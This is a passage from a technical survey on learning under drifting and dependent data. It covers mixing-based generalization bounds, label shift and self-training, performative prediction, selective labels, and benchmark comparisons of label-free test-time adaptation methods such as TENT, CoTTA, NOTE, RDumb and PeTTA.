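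For the bound to hold with probability $1-\delta$, the argument also requires $\delta$ to exceed the mixing penalty $2(m-1)\,\beta(a)$. For $\delta=0.05$ and $m=50$, $\beta(100)$ must be below about 0.0005. If all 20 weekly bounds have to hold simultaneously, each can use only a twentieth of $\delta$, and the limit drops to about 0.00003.

The table assumes that $\beta(a)=e^{-a/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a memory time measured in inputs. It uses the shortest blocks that keep the penalty below 0.025. The last column gives the number of independent inputs that would estimate one average loss equally well, if the correlation between losses decays at the same rate as $\beta(a)$.

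| Memory time $\tau$ | Block length | Usable blocks $m$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | Equivalent independent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 454 | 0.05 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 85 | 58 | 0.13 | 500 |
| 100 | 626 | 7 | 0.38 | 50 |

The block argument is pessimistic by a factor of seven to ten here, partly because it must hold for every classifier in the family and for any kind of dependence within a block. But even in the optimistic column, the effective sample size is 95% smaller than the actual sample size when $\tau$ is 10.

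Kuznetsov and Mohri's published bound is slightly too tight. For a loss between 0 and 1, it includes the term $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta')/(8m)}$, where $\delta'$ is $\delta$ after subtracting the mixing penalty. The proof divides each block's influence by the size of the whole sample, but the average at that point covers only half the sample. The term should be $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta')/(2m)}$, which is twice as large. With $m=50$ and $\delta'=0.05$, the term is 0.19 instead of 0.10.

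Inputs from consecutive weeks can also be dependent. The proof for self-training treats the old classifier as fixed when the new batch arrives, but if Monday's first inputs resemble Sunday's last ones, the old classifier has in effect already trained on some of them. Dropping the first $a$ inputs of each week limits the effect of this dependence to an additional $\beta(a)$.

Dependence in the data does not affect the bound for a frozen classifier, because that bound has no sampling term. It only makes the classifier's starting loss and the weekly shift harder to estimate.

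### When the data drift and depend on the past

Most older results on mixing assume a stationary process, meaning one whose distribution never changes. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008), for example, makes this assumption and uses the same alternating blocks. Such results can apply within a week of slow drift but not across 20 weeks.

Kuznetsov and Mohri drop the assumption of stationarity. Their bound on future loss adds a discrepancy term, similar to the one Wang and colleagues take from online learning. More data don't shrink this term. In the weekly example, the inequality that bounds a frozen classifier's loss also limits the discrepancy between neighbouring weeks to $1.414\times0.01\approx0.014$.

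They also show that some form of mixing is necessary, at least for one kind of error. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether every input will be $x_1$ or every input will be $x_2$. This process is stationary, but $\beta(a)$ is 1/2 for every $a$, because the first observation reveals the whole future. A learner that has seen 10,000 copies of $x_1$ has in effect made one observation and knows nothing about the label of $x_2$. Its error averaged over both outcomes of the toss can therefore stay high however long it watches, but its error on the stream it is actually in can be zero, since $x_2$ will never appear. An operator usually cares about the second error, and the theorem does not show that mixing is necessary for that one. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) gives bounds that need neither stationarity nor mixing, using a discrepancy that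 can be estimated from data under mild assumptions.

Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, study a learner that predicts one observation at a time and then finds out its loss. Let the total drift over $T$ observations grow no faster than $T^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha<1$, and let $\beta(k)$ fall at least as fast as $k^{-r}$. Their learner trains on every $k$-th recent observation and gradually lengthens both the spacing and the window. Its average excess loss, compared with the best classifier at each moment, then falls at least as fast as

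$$T^{-\frac{(1-\alpha)\,r}{3+3r}}.$$

This rate can be very slow. With bounded total drift ($\alpha=0$) and $r=1$, halving it takes 64 times as many observations. With $\alpha=1/2$ and the same $r$, it takes about 4,000 times as many. If dependence fades almost instantly and $\alpha=0$, it takes 8 times as many.

This theorem does not cover the weekly example, because the data there may keep moving by 0.01 a week, which makes the total drift grow in proportion to $T$. Hanneke and Yang give a separate result for steady drift, which assumes independent observations. If the discrepancy between consecutive observations is at most $\gamma$, the average excess loss is at most of order $(d\gamma)^{1/3}$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. Spreading the weekly 0.014 evenly over 10,000 inputs gives $\gamma\approx1.4\times10^{-6}$. With $d=10$, the bound is about 0.024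 times an unknown constant, and the learner should train on roughly the latest 17,000 inputs, or less than two weeks of data. The bound does not grow with the number of weeks. But the result assumes that the learner sees the true label of every input, so it can't be applied to self-training.

### The mixing rate is usually unknown

An operator needs to know $\alpha$ and $r$ to choose the spacing in Hanneke and Yang's method, and needs a value for $\beta(a)$ to choose a block length. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) states that there is no practical way to find the mixing rate of an unknown process, or even to tell whether it mixes, without knowing something else about it. *Generalization for slowly mixing processes* (Maurer, 2023) notes that even for a process with finitely many states, the number of observations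 needed to estimate the mixing time depends on the mixing time itself.

Maurer's bound is less sensitive to a wrong guess of the mixing time. Block arguments require twice as many observations when the mixing time doubles, whereas his bound only subtracts the mixing time from the sample size. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, the expected loss is at most the largest loss in the sample, plus $2L$ times the average distance from an input to its nearest neighbour among inputs at least $\tau$ steps older, plus a mixing coefficient and a small remainder. With 10,000 inputs in the unit ball, $\tau=100$ and 95% confidence, the remainder is 0.0016.

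The distance term can make the bound loose when the data occupy many dimensions. If the data fill a ten-dimensional unit ball evenly and $L=1$, the term is at least 0.72, twice the nearest-neighbour distance calculated earlier. In two dimensions it can be about 0.013. The bound therefore suits data that occupy few dimensions, and the operator can check whether theirs do by computing the distance term. The bound also assumes stationarity and a training loss near zero on almost every input.

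Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, relax the mixing condition instead. They require only that the expected loss, given the data up to $d$ steps ago, be close to its long-run average. This can be far easier to satisfy. Suppose a camera's brightness varies slowly over the day and changes each loss by at most 0.001. The brightness may take hours to mix, and the β-mixing coefficients reflect that however little it affects the loss. The condition on losses already holds to within about 0.001 if the rest of the loss is independent from frame to frame. A practical check is to label a few hundred consecutive inputs and measure how far apart two of them must be before their losses are uncorrelated. This check covers only one classifier, while the condition has to hold for every classifier in the family.

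Chatterjee et al. and Abélès et al. prove bounds that hold for any learning algorithm, while some earlier results required an algorithm whose output changes little when one training example changes. Both still assume that the distribution is stationary or converges to a stationary one.

### When the class proportions move

The growth factor in the exponential theorem comes from matching each input in the old distribution with one of the same class in the new distribution. If one class becomes more common, some inputs have no partner. The argument can be repaired by allowing for the change. If no class becomes more than $\omega$ times as common in a step, the share of wrong pseudo-labels is at most $\omega$ times what it was before, and the growth factor becomes

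$$\frac{2\,\omega}{1-sR}.$$

When a class grows steadily from 50% to 90% of the data, the weekly values of $\omega$ multiply to only 1.8. If it then shrinks back to 50%, the other class grows from 10% to 50% and contributes another factor of 5. These corrections are small compared with 20 weekly doublings, which multiply to about a million.

In the bounds based on $W_1$, a small change in class proportions counts as a large shift. In the weekly example, the two classes sit near opposite poles, so turning a negative example into a positive one moves its input by 2 and its label by 2, a combined distance of 2.83. A weekly shift of 0.01 therefore lets the class proportions change by only about 0.35 percentage points. A change from 50% to 60% positive would be a shift of 0.28 and would add 0.40 to the frozen classifier's bound, even though the true loss can rise by at most a tenth of the gap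 between the two classes' average losses.

An example shows how label shift affects pseudo-labels. Inputs lie on a line, and each class follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at $-1.645$ for negatives and $+1.645$ for positives. With equal proportions, the best boundary is at 0 and misclassifies 5% of each class. Then positives fall to 10% of the data, while the distribution within each class stays the same. In a batch of 10,000, the old classifier labels 1,400 inputs positive, of which 450 are really negative. Its overall error rate is still 5%, but nearly a third of its positive labels are wrong.

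Now let the operator self-train on unlimited data with the ramp loss, adjusting only the position of the boundary:

| Round | Boundary | Error rate | Share of positives found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.6% | 84% |
| 2 | 1.06 | 3.1% | 72% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 3.8% | 64% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 4.5% | 56% |
| 5 | 1.74 | 5.4% | 46% |

The best boundary for the new proportions is at 0.67, and the first round of retraining moves the boundary almost exactly there. But more of the inputs near the boundary lie on the side of the common class, so the ramp loss pushes it further into the rare class with each additional round. After five rounds the classifier is worse than the frozen one. If the operator keeps retraining, the classifier will eventually label everything negative and have an error rate of 10%. With equal proportions the two sides balance and the boundary stays at 0, which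 is why the Gaussian theorem of Kumar and colleagues can guarantee perfect tracking.

An operator who knows the new proportions doesn't need to retrain at all in this example. They can also estimate them. If the classifier flags a share $r$ of positives and a share $f$ of negatives, and flags a share $q$ of the new batch, the share of positives in that batch is

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Here $r=0.95$, $f=0.05$ and $q=0.14$, so $\pi=0.10$. Each prediction's odds are then multiplied by the ratio of the new class odds to the old class odds. An input to which the old model assigned a 70% probability of being positive now has a 21% probability. The correction moves the boundary directly to 0.67.

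The formula assumes that $r$ and $f$ haven't changed, which requires the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same. Under gradual shift it usually doesn't. If the negatives drift 0.3 towards the boundary, $f$ rises to 0.089 and the formula gives 14% positives instead of 10%, because it counts the extra false positives as positives. Errors also grow when the classifier is weak. With $r=0.6$ and $f=0.4$, an error of 1 percentage point in $q$ becomes an error of 5 points in $\pi$. Dependence between inputs also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of $\pi$ is 0.4 points with 10,000 independent inputs, but 5.5 points if dependence reduces the batch to an effective size of 50. An operator can measure $r$ and $f$ again with a few new labels, but the correction then requires labelled data.

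### Batches that hold mostly one class

In test-time adaptation, dependence and label shift occur together and over much shorter periods. On a motorway, a batch of 64 consecutive camera images may show almost nothing but cars, even if the class proportions are stable over a month.

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. Normally these statistics come from the training data. Many adaptation methods recompute them from the current test batch, because that removes any change that affects all images alike. Suppose a feature equals $+1$ for cars and $-1$ for pedestrians, and fog raises it by 3:

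| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Cars after normalising | Pedestrians after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cars, half pedestrians | 3 | 1 | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| 90% cars | 3.8 | 0.6 | $+0.33$ | $-3$ |
| Only cars | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

Normalizing a balanced batch removes the effect of the fog, and the feature is as useful as before. But if the batch contains only cars, normalizing removes the information that they are cars. Real features vary a little from car to car, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies this variation, so about half of the cars end up on the pedestrians' side of zero.

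Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured how much this matters. They trained a network on clean photographs and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, with corruptions at their most severe, once in random order and once in an order that made consecutive images tend to share a class. Average error rates in per cent were:

| Method | Random order | Correlated order |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 42.3 | 42.3 |
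| Statistics from the test batch | 21.6 | 73.4 |
| TENT | 18.8 | 76.4 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 |

TENT recomputes the statistics and also adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident. CoTTA trains on predictions averaged over time and over altered copies of each image. Both more than halved the frozen classifier's error when the images arrived in random order, but nearly doubled it when the same images arrived in a correlated order. Larger batches reduced the increase in error because they are more likely to contain several classes.

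TENT also made more errors than the frozen classifier on data with a natural order. On driving images with artificial rain, the frozen classifier's error rate was 12.3% and TENT's was 39.6%. The difference was slight on movement data from people wearing accelerometers, where the error rates were 62.6% and 64.1%.

### Correcting the outputs, the statistics or the memory

*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAME, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its output probabilities, so that inputs with similar features in the same batch tend to receive the same label. LAME handles each batch separately, so an error in one batch can't affect the next. When most of a batch belongs to one class, inputs with similar features usually share a label, and the adjustment helps. On a randomly ordered stream with balanced classes, LAME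 did slightly worse than no adaptation.

Boudiaf and colleagues also explain why methods like TENT are dangerous in correlated streams, even apart from the normalisation statistics. Making predictions more confident pushes the decision boundary away from the current inputs. If several consecutive batches contain only one class, the boundary keeps moving away from it and can pass over another class that hasn't appeared for a while. The model then confidently mislabels the next inputs from that class. In one of their tests, the model's uncertainty fell as intended at three learning rates but its accuracy collapsed at two of them, which an operator without labels would not have noticed.

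Accuracy also depends heavily on the settings. Boudiaf and colleagues tuned TENT on each of 12 scenarios and tested those settings on the others. In the worst case, TENT was 66 points less accurate than the frozen model. When they chose the settings by average accuracy over many scenarios, no existing method outperformed the frozen model.

NOTE changes both the statistics and the data that the model adapts to:

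- For each image, it compares the statistics of that image alone with those from training, and corrects the latter only if the difference is too large to be chance. No other image in the batch has any influence.
- It keeps a memory of 64 recent inputs, and the model adapts to these instead of the latest batch. When the memory is full, a new input with an under-represented predicted class replaces one from the most common class. Inputs from the most common class replace each other at random, in a way that gives old and new inputs an equal chance of staying.

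Most of NOTE's advantage on CIFAR-10-C comes from the normalisation layer. Without any adaptation over time, this layer reduced the error from 42.3% to 24.6%, and the memory reduced it by another 3.5 points in the correlated stream. So most of the gain involved no feedback that could accumulate errors. The memory mattered more on CIFAR-100-C, where the layer reduced the error from 66.6% to 54.5% and the full method reached 47.0%. Balancing the memory by predicted class added little. A memory that sampled evenly over time and ignored classes had errors of 20.5% on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream and 48.2% on the CIFAR-100-C one, compared with 21.1% and 47.0% for NOTE.

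The comparison isn't quite fair to the other methods, since NOTE requires training the network with its special layer, whereas TENT and LAME work with an existing model. The test sets also have equal numbers of each class overall, but a balanced memory would represent the stream badly in a deployment where 95% of inputs belong to one class.

Another approach treats each batch as a case of label shift. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes how a method called ROID estimates class proportions from the model's average prediction $\hat p$ over the batch and then smooths them:

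$$\bar p=\frac{\hat p+\gamma}{1+\gamma N_c},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of classes. Take ten classes and a batch in which the average prediction is 91% cars and 1% for everything else. With $\gamma=0.1$ the smoothed share of cars is 51%, and with $\gamma=1$ it is 17%. Heavier smoothing is safer when the estimate is unreliable, but it also corrects less. The estimate comes from the model's own predictions, so a model that wrongly calls everything a car will seem to confirm itself.

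Two methods from 2023 combine similar ideas. RoTTA, by Yuan, Xie and Li, keeps a class-balanced memory that favours recent and confident inputs, and updates the normalisation statistics slowly. SAR, by Niu, Wu and colleagues, skips inputs with very uncertain predictions and looks for parameters that can change slightly with hardly any effect on the loss. SAR works best with normalisation layers that use only one input at a time, which many newer networks have, including most transformers. These networks avoid the problem with batch statistics, but the decision boundary can still keep moving away from a class that fills several batches in a row.

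No bound for gradual self-training directly covers these methods, because they update the model after every small batch and often don't use hard pseudo-labels. The $1/\sqrt n$ sampling term in those bounds still gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.125 for a batch of 64 independent images, but it rises to 1 if the images are so dependent that the batch has an effective sample size of 1.

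### When the classifier changes its own data

Unlike the drift considered so far, some drift is caused by the classifier itself. Spammers rewrite messages that a filter blocks, and loan applicants change whatever they believe the bank looks at. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction in a paper of that name. Deploying a classifier with parameters $\theta$ produces a distribution $D(\theta)$, and retraining on data from $D(\theta)$ gives new parameters, which produce another distribution.

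Whether this settles down depends on three constants. The sensitivity $S$ limits how strongly the data respond: changing the parameters by a distance $u$ moves the distribution by at most $Su$ in $W_1$. The smoothness $H$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as an example moves. The curvature $K$ says how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. Take two classifiers a distance $u$ apart. Their data differ by at most $Su$, so the gradients of the average loss differ by at most $HSu$, and the two retrained classifiers can then be at most $HSu/K$ apart. Repeated retraining therefore converges to a single stable classifier if

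$$S<\frac{K}{H}.$$

For example, suppose retraining sets a cut-off to the average of some feature in the latest data, and people respond to a cut-off $\theta$ by moving that average to $10-S\theta$. With squared loss, $K$ and $H$ are equal, so the condition is $S<1$. If $S=0.5$ and the cut-off starts at 0, retraining moves it to 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, approaching 6.67. If $S=1.1$, it moves to 10, $-1$, 11.1, $-2.2$ and so on, and each correction overshoots by more than the last.

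The theorem assumes true labels and a loss with positive curvature everywhere. The ramp loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't extend to gradual self-training. If the loss is convex, an operator can add curvature by penalising large parameters, which makes each retraining step smaller. The stable classifier is the best one for the data that result from deploying it, but deploying a different classifier might produce data that are easier to classify.

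Feedback increases the path length in the error bounds. If retraining moves the parameters by 0.05 a week and $S=0.5$, it adds at most 0.025 to the weekly shift of 0.01, so the path length over 20 weeks rises from 0.2 to as much as 0.7. People respond to a frozen classifier only once, although their response may take months. This is a reason to retrain less often that the other bounds don't capture, but it is weaker when attackers learn to exploit a classifier that never changes.

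### When the classifier decides which outcomes anyone sees

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Unlike performative effects, they can arise even if applicants don't react to the bank's decisions, because those decisions determine which outcomes the bank can check.

Suppose a classifier approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 350 of them default. Of the 3,000 it rejects, 1,800 would have repaid. The bank sees an error rate of 5% among approved applicants, while the true rate among all applicants is 21.5%. From the observed outcomes alone, the bank can conclude only that the true rate is between 3.5% (if every rejection was right) and 33.5% (if every rejection was wrong). Collecting data on more loans approved in the same way doesn't narrow this range, because its width equals the share of applicants rejected.

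Retraining on the approved loans makes the problem worse under gradual shift. If the rejected group becomes more reliable over the years, the lender will have no repayment records that reveal the change, and the classifier can go on rejecting these people indefinitely. Hanneke and Yang's guarantee for drifting data doesn't apply here, because it requires that the learner observes its loss after every prediction. Self-training has a related problem, because checking the accuracy of its pseudo-labels requires outcomes, even though producing them does not. A check that covers only approved cases can miss most of the mistakes.

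The bank can work around this problem by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it approves 60 of the 3,000 and 36 of them repay, it can estimate that 60% of the rejections were wrong, plus or minus 12 percentage points. The estimate of the overall error rate is then 21.5%, plus or minus about 4 points. The bank makes 24 bad loans to get this estimate. Releasing a random sample isn't acceptable for a filter that blocks dangerous material, but people can review the blocked items instead.

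| Violation | Symptom | Affected term | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence within a step | Weekly results vary more than the sample size would suggest | Sampling term: $1/\sqrt n$ becomes $1/\sqrt m$ | Spread the sample over more days, places or users |
| Label shift | The share of inputs assigned to each class changes | Growth factor, multiplied by $\omega$; path length in $W_1$ | Estimate the proportions and reweight, if each class still looks the same |
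| Correlated test batches | Shuffling a stored stream changes the predictions | Sampling term, in rough terms; the bounds don't cover most of these methods | Statistics from single inputs or training data; a memory of varied inputs; correcting outputs only |
| Performative feedback | The data shift after each new release | Path length $T\Delta$ | Smaller or less frequent updates |
| Selective labels | No outcomes for one of the possible decisions | Every loss estimated from labels, by up to the share of cases unseen | Random approvals or manual review of rejected cases |

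## Running label-free adaptation over long periods

TENT more than halved the frozen classifier's error in a single pass over the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C, shown in random order. A deployed model may make far more updates than one pass requires, and each update starts from weights that all the earlier ones have changed. On longer streams, several methods that do well on one pass end up much worse than the frozen model.

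### What one update does

TENT, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains only the scale and the shift that the normalisation layers apply to each feature after standardising it. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, write its loss as the average entropy of the predictions,

$$L=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\ln p_{ic},$$

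where $B$ is the batch size and $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for input $i$. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and largest when every class is equally likely. TENT takes one gradient step per batch and carries the new values over to the next.

With two classes, let $a$ be the log-odds of the positive class, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$. A gradient step pushes $a$ away from zero with a strength of $a\,p(1-p)$. The push is strongest at a confidence of about 82% and fades when the prediction is nearly certain or nearly undecided. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. Because all inputs share the same shift, it moves towards the class with the stronger total push.

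Suppose a batch has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and a change in lighting has raised the scores. The positives have log-odds of 1.5. Of the negatives, 30 have $-1$ and are still right, but 20 have 0.5 and are now wrong. The model therefore labels 70 inputs positive. The total push upwards is 13.5, including 2.4 from the mislabelled negatives, and the push downwards is only 5.9. If TENT adjusts only the shift, this happens:

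| Shift | Inputs labelled positive | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 50 | 0.57 | 100% |
| 0 (start) | 70 | 0.54 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 0.37 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.17 | 50% |

Lowering the shift by 1 would correct every prediction, but it would raise the entropy, so gradient descent increases the shift instead. Once the shift passes 1, the model has collapsed: it classifies every input as positive, and no input produces a gradient that would lower the shift. If the shift grows large enough, the model will still classify negatives as positive after the lighting returns to normal.

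Training the scale as well can prevent this. If TENT does so in this example, the scale grows faster than the shift, all predictions become confident, and the pushes fade before the other 30 negatives cross over. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the 20 errors are now made with high confidence. This outcome depends on the gap between the two groups of negatives. If corruption blurs the classes into a single cloud, the boundary can keep moving towards the cloud's edge, where there are fewer inputs.

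Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested TENT's objective on a toy model with one normalisation layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, accuracy either became high and stable or improved at first and then collapsed.

### Averaging, restoring and resetting

CoTTA, a 2022 method by Qin Wang and colleagues, tries to keep errors from building up by using two copies of the network. The student trains on each batch using pseudo-labels from the teacher, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step.

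Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test such methods for longer. Each image from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, gets two corruptions, one of which fades as the other grows. A run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. CCC has three levels of difficulty, and within each level the frozen model's accuracy stays nearly constant throughout a run. The table compares accuracies, in per cent, on CCC and on a stream a tenth as long, made by joining the standard ImageNet corruptions end to end.

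| Method | Short stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA minimises entropy but skips uncertain inputs and inputs whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving away from the original weights. RDumb is ETA with all weights reset to their original values every 1,000 steps. On the short stream, ETA and CoTTA looked clearly better than the frozen model, but both did worse than it on CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. EATA did well with this network, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model.

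Resetting loses little accuracy in these tests because ETA adapts quickly. On held-out corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The reset interval didn't need precise tuning. Accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps, but fell to 42.1% at 125 steps.

CoTTA restores each weight once every 1,000 steps on average, the same rate as RDumb. But CoTTA restores weights at different times, so when one is restored, most of the others in the network have drifted. That may be why restoration protects CoTTA so much less than it protects RDumb.

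### When old conditions return

A surveillance camera encounters the same lighting every day, so an operator can check whether a model does as well on the hundredth evening as on the first. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, tested this by running through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 20 times, about 3 million images in all. They did the same with ImageNet-C. Their batches were class-correlated, which makes these streams harder than CCC in that respect. Error rates in per cent were:

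| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 99.9 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| RDumb | 31.1 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |

TRIBE, which keeps the frozen model as a third network to steady the other two, can still fail after many visits. On ImageNet-C, its error was slightly lower than the frozen model's on visit 10 but was 96.5% on visit 12. On CIFAR-10-C, it looked nearly stable for 20 visits, and the risk of failure became clear only when Hoang and colleagues extended the test to 40.

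To explain collapse, they analyse a classifier that represents each of two classes by a Gaussian and updates the means from its own labels. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Their inequality guarantees that the estimated centre of class 0 keeps drifting towards class 1 as long as

$$d>(1-\epsilon)\,|\mu_0-\mu_1|,$$

where $d$ is its distance from the true centre of class 1, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the true centres. If these are at 0 and 2 and $\epsilon$ stays at 0.1, the guaranteed drift ends at 0.2. If $\epsilon$ rises to 0.5, it continues to 1, halfway between the classes. A constant error rate therefore needn't cause collapse, but drift can itself raise the error rate. In a simulation with 600 batches of 10, Hoang and colleagues flipped 10% of the correct positive labels at every step. The cluster for class 0 eventually covered all the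 data, while without the flips both clusters stayed in place.

Classes with similar features are most at risk. When RoTTA collapsed on CIFAR-10-C, it labelled almost every animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles.

Hoang and colleagues' method, PeTTA, measures how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from their original values. The farther they have moved, the more strongly PeTTA pulls the student towards the original weights and the more slowly it updates the teacher. It also penalises predictions that differ from those of the frozen original model. On ImageNet-C, the full method reduced the average error from 93.4% to 60.5%. The penalty alone reduced it to 68.1%, so most of the gain came from comparing predictions with those of a model that never changes.

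### Resetting only when predictions concentrate

A periodic reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when predictions become concentrated on a few classes, and usually reset only part of the network. They average the model's raw scores over a batch, convert the averages to class probabilities $\hat p_c$, and compute

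$$C_t=\sum_c \hat p_c\ln\hat p_c .$$

With 1,000 classes, $C_t$ is $-6.9$ if the probability is spread evenly over all of them, $-4.6$ if it is spread evenly over 100, $-2.3$ over 10, and 0 if it is all on one class. The method compares $C_t$ with a running average of its earlier values and resets when $C_t$ is higher. The running average starts at a high value and returns to it after each reset, so that the method doesn't reset again immediately.

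This rule will also reset healthy models. Suppose the running average starts 4 above a steady $C_t$ and keeps 99.5% of its old value at each step, as in one of the paper's ablations. The gap falls to 2 after 138 steps and to 0.1 after about 740, and from then on ordinary variation between batches can trigger a reset. Lim and colleagues argue that these false alarms are useful because a skewed batch would have produced a skewed update. In one test, lowering the threshold made false alarms more common and improved accuracy.

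The reset starts at the output end of the network, where damage from wrong labels tends to appear first. The share of layers to reset is a fixed minimum plus an amount proportional to how far $C_t$ exceeds the average. If the share is one half and the network has 15 layers, the last eight return to their original weights. The method also pulls the weights that mattered most in earlier conditions back towards their averages from those conditions.

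Lim and colleagues added each kind of reset to ROID. The last two columns of the table come from a stream that repeats four severe ImageNet corruptions 20 times. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | Visit 1 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| With periodic full resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| With triggered partial resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

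The model gained 7 points between its first and 20th visits with triggered resets, but hardly improved with periodic resets. Triggered resets also have a large advantage on CCC-Hard, but Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of a held-out CCC-Hard split. With a vision transformer and ETA, triggered resets beat periodic ones by only about 1 point at every level.

Their ablation leaves unclear how much the timing of resets matters. Replacing the trigger with a fixed interval lowered accuracy on CCC-Hard from 21.4% to 17.2%, but that interval was 20,000 steps, 20 times as long as RDumb's. Replacing partial resets with full ones lowered accuracy to 16.0%, which is clearer evidence that it matters which parts of the model are reset.

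### Why a slowly averaged teacher still drifts

In CoTTA and RoTTA, the teacher's weights are a running average, usually with a factor of $\beta=0.999$. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write out that average after $n$ steps as

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\,\theta^{\text{student}}_i ,$$

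where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. Their share, $\beta^n$, halves every 693 steps. The rest comes from students that trained on the teacher's own labels, including the wrong ones. As the teacher absorbs their errors, its labels get worse, and the next student learns from those.

A simple model shows how averaging the teacher delays the damage from wrong labels. Suppose these labels always pull the student a distance $u$ beyond its teacher. If the teacher is fixed, the student stays at $u$. If the teacher is a running average of the student with $\beta=0.999$, it moves $0.001u$ towards the student at each step, and the student moves the same amount further away. Twenty passes through ImageNet-C take about 23,000 steps with batches of 64, which moves the teacher $23u$. With $\beta=0.9999$, the teacher moves only $2.3u$ in 20 passes, but $12u$ in 100. Real drift may be faster,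 since $u$ can grow as the labels get worse.

Sójka and colleagues observed this delay in CoTTA. With $\beta=0.9999$, CoTTA did better than a version with a fixed teacher over 20 passes of ImageNet-C, but much worse over 100.

They gave four methods a fixed teacher by setting $\beta=1$ and taking the final predictions from the student. The student can still improve on its teacher because the two receive differently altered versions of each image. In AdaContrast, for instance, the student learns to give altered copies of one image similar features. PETAL is a probabilistic method of the same general kind. Accuracies with batches of 64 were:

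| Method | ImageNet-C, 20 passes: averaged teacher | Fixed teacher | CCC: averaged teacher | Fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 18.8 | 40.4 | 2.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 | 32.9 | 1.1 | 21.7 |
| PETAL | 36.8 | 32.3 | 13.1 | 16.3 |

The frozen model scored 18.0% on ImageNet-C and 16.8% on CCC. Across five long streams and two batch sizes, the original methods finished at least one percentage point below the frozen model in 21 of 40 cases, while the versions with a fixed teacher did so in three. The share of images that the frozen model got right but the adapted model got wrong rose over time in most runs with averaged teachers but stayed level in runs with fixed teachers.

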